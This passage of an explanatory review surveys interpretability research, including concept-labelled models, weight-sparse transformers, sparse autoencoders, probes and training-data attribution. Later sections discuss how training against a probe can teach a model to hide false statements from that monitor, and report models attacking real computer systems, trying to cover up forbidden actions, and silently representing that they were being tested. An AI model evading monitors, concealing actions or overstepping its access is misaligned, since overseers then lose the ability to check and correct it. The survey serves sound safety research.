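A concept can affect the text and still have a misleading label. Guide Labs acknowledges this with the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. To check the labels, it had Mistral rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens its direction promotes most. Steerling's labels averaged 3.77 out of 5 after mid-training. Mistral had also named the concepts, so this isn't an independent test.

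A trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model shows how easily labels can drift. When the output layer kept receiving the correct concepts half the time, the score for how well names matched tokens reached about 3.7. When that share fell to zero early in training, the score stalled near 2.6. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the difference.

Guide Labs also asked eight people to rate how well different names fitted 34 concepts, based on words typical of the text behind each concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts no more than 2.72. This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of texts, but the raters never saw how Steerling uses the concepts. The single-concept test from the knee x-rays would be more direct, since it compares how much the model's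 value for a concept and the true label each reveal about the answer.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect labelled concepts better and separate them more cleanly from unknown ones, and that more training text improves the match between concept names and tokens. These results cover only the concept module. The layers that produce the hidden state remain opaque at every model size.

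Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. Steerling's concept loss is 0.002, but if a typical chunk has eight labels out of 33,732, a model that gave every concept the same small probability everywhere would score about 0.0022. The company's other detection figure, an AUC of 96.2%, is more informative. The forecasts for the separation between known and unknown concepts, where a lower score is better, were less successful. The forecast based on computation alone was too pessimistic, but the more detailed one, based on model size and data, predicted a score of 0.62 when the actual score was 1.55. Instruction tuning then raised the score to 2.86, so the known and unknown concepts overlap more in the version meant for conversation.

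### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable instead of only its last step. Each internal unit in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, too many for anyone to follow. To remove most of these connections, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training progressed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

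The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could perform it with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

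The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head, which copies information between positions, finds the mark and copies its type. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections in total, so a person could plausibly trace them all.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects every opening bracket, averages the detections over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The researchers predicted that this would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, but two in 80 give 0.025, which is less than the 0.125 from a single bracket in 8 tokens. When they tested longer lists, the model made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary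 models of similar ability.

This is a clear case of researchers reading a language model's parts, predicting a fault and confirming it. The work was slow, taking about a day of a researcher's time per circuit, and the team chose three tasks that looked simple.

Gao and colleagues' models need much more computation than Steerling's concepts do. The researchers call them "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. One reason for the inefficiency is that training still calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. If one weight in a thousand stays nonzero, a model with 10 million working weights needs updates for 10 billion. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable, though enlarging it while keeping the same number of working weights improves both capability and readability. The researchers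 have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of working weights.

Finding small circuits for chosen tasks doesn't show that the rest of the model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero and noted where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark", and kept the best one.

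To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring it only elsewhere had to recover at most 25%. The strictest count included only rules that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
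| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable description about sixfold, but about 90% of the sparse model's working weights still had none. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that affected predictions most had a reliable description. Some of the others may do several unrelated jobs, and such a weight could lack a reliable description even if a person could understand each job separately.

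## Can inspection after training do the same work on large language models?

An engineer can also look for readable parts in the internal activity of an ordinary language model without changing the model. At each position in a text, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers. Researchers mostly interpret these lists with probes and sparse autoencoders.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. For example, someone runs the model on 500 true and 500 false statements, records one layer's activations x at the end of each statement, and fits a logistic regression with the score w·x + c to tell the two groups apart. If the score also separates new true and false statements, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, though the model may not use it. A probe covers one concept, and someone has to choose that concept and label examples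 beforehand.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites the activity as

x = f1v1 + f2v2 + ... + b + e

Each v is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each f is how active that feature is, b is a constant and e is the remainder that the features don't account for. Training the autoencoder minimises the size of e plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Afterwards, a person or another language model names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Steerling-8B splits its activity in a similar way, but it learned its concepts during its own training. A sparse autoencoder is fitted to an existing model, so its features are not guaranteed to match the model's concepts.

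### Switching off features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a linear classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as its input. To create the fault, they trained the classifier on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly.

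Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error would change if each feature were zero. Testing thousands of features one at a time is slow, so the researchers use the slope of the error. If a feature's activation is 2 and the error falls by 0.3 per unit of activation, switching the feature off should raise the error by about 0.6.
2. Read the texts that activate each influential feature, and judge whether it has anything to do with the profession.
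3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train further on the same biased data.

The first step found 67 influential features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal.

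| Repair | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck on the model's activity | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features off, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
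| Training on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Here, more training on biased data didn't make the model rely on gender again, though it could have, just as a model can use inhalers as a proxy for a deleted asthma term. Choosing features by reading them also worked at least as well as choosing them with labels that SHIFT never used.

The researchers gave up on interpreting the model's own neurons because they could make sense of almost none of them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in today's models are understandable without an autoencoder, and that the hard-to-interpret neurons of earlier networks had ordinary, mostly fixable causes. If that is right, the poor result for neurons may reflect Pythia-70M more than language models in general.

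The test may have been too easy. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler repair, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. A classifier trained on the remaining text got 93.7% of professions right and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with more training. Switching off only the ten features that respond directly to individual words gave 85.6%. Deleting gendered words requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to reveal problems that nobody suspected. But Marks and colleagues had deliberately introduced this problem, so their experiment doesn't test whether a person would discover it.

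*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the repair on three language models. Its method, CircuitLasso, roughly matched SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time. The experiments used the same biographies, so the same objection applies.

Deleting words can't help when a model needs to recognise gender but should not draw conclusions from it. Shan and Mueller tested such a case in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, using Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model. Switching off selected features reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising the demographics associated with names. This is better evidence that sparse features can separate two related uses of the same information.

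Casademunt and others (2025) moved the removal into training. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, deletes chosen directions from the model's activity so that the model learns the new task without relying on them. The post about SHIFT lists this among the follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, but describes the settings as still fairly artificial.

All these repairs depend on a feature keeping its meaning across different kinds of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a "refusal" feature that researchers found using text formatted as chat, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. An autoencoder's features depend on the text it was trained on, so switching off a feature may remove more or less than its name suggests.

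### Do sparse features make better probes?

If sparse features match real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer labelled examples than a probe on the raw activity, just as a regression on ten well-chosen inputs needs fewer examples than a regression on 200. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

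For each task, they ran the model on the texts and recorded its activity at the last token. To build the sparse probe, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The ordinary methods, which used the raw activity, were logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network.

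A researcher who tries many sparse probes and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with sparse probes added, and compared the test scores of the two picks. Validation data can't reliably identify the best method when labels are noisy or inputs will shift, so in those two cases they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

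| Condition | Range tested | Effect of sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Enough balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse on average; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks, 300 test examples each | Often worse than logistic regression |

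The shifted inputs included translated texts, harder versions of two language tests, and questions that replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature that responds to mentions of living rooms scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Its name was accurate for English but did not indicate that it would fail on French. When the researchers had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best one, AUROC on the shifted data rose by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. Those gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

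The results for scarce data fit the earlier theory that a restriction saves data only if it keeps most of the signal. Sparse probes did better when they could use more features and when the autoencoder was less sparse, which suggests that the strictest versions discarded useful information. The ordinary logistic regression was also penalised, so it was a much stronger baseline than unpenalised least squares would have been.

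Kantamneni and colleagues trace one of the earlier results favoring sparse features, from Anthropic, partly to a weak baseline. The Anthropic study took each feature's highest activation across all the tokens of a text and did the same with the raw activity, for which this method works badly. With this pooling, sparse probes beat the ordinary last-token methods on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use.

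Zhang and others reported in 2025 that features with single meanings make models more robust to noise, small samples and new domains. Much of their evidence comes from image networks trained in ways that encourage such features. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used an autoencoder to re-express the activations of language models that had already been trained. This can lose information but can't change what the model has learned, so both findings may be right.

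Sparse features did help the researchers find faults in datasets. One feature that responds to ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar test, and the sentences it flagged were often ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. In another dataset, a punctuation feature separated human from machine text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the machine texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often ended in a space. Ordinary logistic regression also revealed both problems once the researchers looked at which texts or tokens it scored highest. The autoencoder's main advantage was convenience, since its features already had descriptions that people could look up.

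### Tracing behaviour to training examples

An engineer who finds a fault in a language model may prefer to correct the training data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, tried this on the open model OLMo 2 7B. A later stage of the model's training used 378,000 pairs of responses to teach it to prefer the accepted response in each pair to the rejected one. Before this stage, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

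Goodfire's probe is a direction in the model's activity instead of a trained classifier:

1. Take 150 harmful prompts that the earlier model refuses and the later one answers. Run both responses through the earlier model, average its activity over each response, and subtract the refusal's average from the answer's. The mean of these differences is the behaviour's direction.
2. Do the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response from the accepted one.
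3. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match the behaviour's direction.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 new prompts. Performance did not worsen on tests of maths, instruction following and excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly worsened maths performance. The swap also adds thousands of examples of refusal, so it is weaker evidence than removal that the original pairs caused the fault. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%.

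Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset. A gradient-based method cost $320, and a language model that judged each pair cost $500. Both reduced the behaviour less than the probe at this scale, but did better when Goodfire removed only a few pairs.

An independent test was less encouraging. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained OLMo 3 7B on a shortened version of its instruction training, with 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during this stage, such as using bold text, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used probes, a language model judge, a gradient method and variants of Goodfire's approach to rank the examples most responsible for each behaviour, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Except for refusal, removing these examples rarely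 worked better than removing random ones.

Removing 10% of the training data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the model's use of bold either. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any training in answering questions brings that character out.

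The methods did work when the researchers planted the cause. The researchers mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model trained on them give harmful answers on other subjects. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
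| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activity, adapted from Goodfire | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The fault Goodfire studied was a loss of refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove reliably, and a distinct group of training pairs had rewarded it. Tracing a fault to the training examples behind it can work when such a group exists. When a behaviour comes from earlier training or from the data as a whole, there may be no small group for even a good probe to find.

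Selecting data this way might also let a model learn from less of it. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), a model trained on the 5% of a dataset that a probe-like filter rated safest was as capable as one trained on the full dataset, and scored much lower for "evil" responses. A random 5% might have taught the model to follow instructions just as well, so the lower "evil" score is clearer evidence that the filter helped.

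### Training on what a probe detects

A probe that detects when a model is making something up could also guide training, by penalising the model whenever the probe's score is high. Critics warn that this will ruin the probe. A model can lower the score by making fewer false statements, or by representing them in a way that the probe no longer recognises. Hiding them from the probe may be easier to learn, especially if training passes gradients through the probe, because the gradients indicate how to alter the model's internal activity to lower the score. Developers would then lose a tool for checking the model, and might not notice because the scores would look good.

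Goodfire accepts in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that naive versions fail like this. In a similar example from its work on gradients, a model learns maths from text written in pirate slang. When the "pirate" direction is removed from each update, the model still learns the slang by representing it another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that let developers choose what a model learns without working against the rest of the training. It calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the updates.

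*Features as Rewards*, published by Goodfire in February 2026, describes a method for reducing hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning changes one copy of the model while a copy of the original stays frozen. The trained copy produces text, the frozen copy processes it, and a probe reads the frozen copy's activity to produce a score, which becomes the reward. Because the probe never reads the trained copy, rearranging that copy's activity can't raise the reward unless its text also changes.

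The trained copy could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy treats as true. Goodfire reports that the method remained effective over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained copy's activity. The second result matters more to this dispute because critics would expect the probe to fail on the trained copy. However, both results come from the company that sells the approach, and they concern statements that people can check against outside sources. If the aim were to remove a hidden goal, nobody would have a list of correct answers to check whether the goal was gone or the probe had stopped detecting it.

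Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This keeps the test reliable only if training that hides something from the first set doesn't also hide it from the second. Two probes that read similar directions in the same layer would probably both miss it.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

Engineers would also like to know before release how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A model could classify every training example correctly by checking either whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or whether the parentheses were properly nested. The two rules disagree on a string such as "())(", which has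 equal numbers but isn't nested. The researchers kept all such strings out of the training data and used them in the final test.

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on the new ones. Li and colleagues looked at how much weight the models' attention heads gave to each position in a string. In some models, a head distinguished positions where the closing marks up to that point outnumbered the opening marks from positions where they did not. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new ones. The researchers found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

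Some heads predicted a behaviour without producing it, like the blood test in the earlier disease example. When the researchers forced the heads to weigh all positions equally, models with one kind of head got worse at the nesting rule, as expected. Models with the more common kind got better, so their heads had been interfering with the rule.

Tests on familiar data would have missed this, because the same intervention reduced accuracy there by only 0.6% on average. If an engineer switches off a component and sees no change on familiar data, the component could still matter on new inputs. Li and colleagues also had advantages engineers rarely have. They knew both candidate rules, and they could compare hundreds of models whose behaviour on the new strings they had measured. Someone with a single large model would have to guess which rules to look for.

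Predicting how training data will affect a model may be more practical, because developers can check the predictions by training the model. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, describes a later Goodfire method that predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress.

### A change of priorities

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on them. Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact, but now favours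 work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Inspection is needed partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic also has to investigate cases where its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and those investigations often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

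A newer tool, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses one language model to describe a list of a model's internal numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. During checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the description to be true or to mean what a reader takes it to mean. Because of this weakness, which is the same as concept leakage, the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning that they don't write down, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that monitor their internal activity directly.
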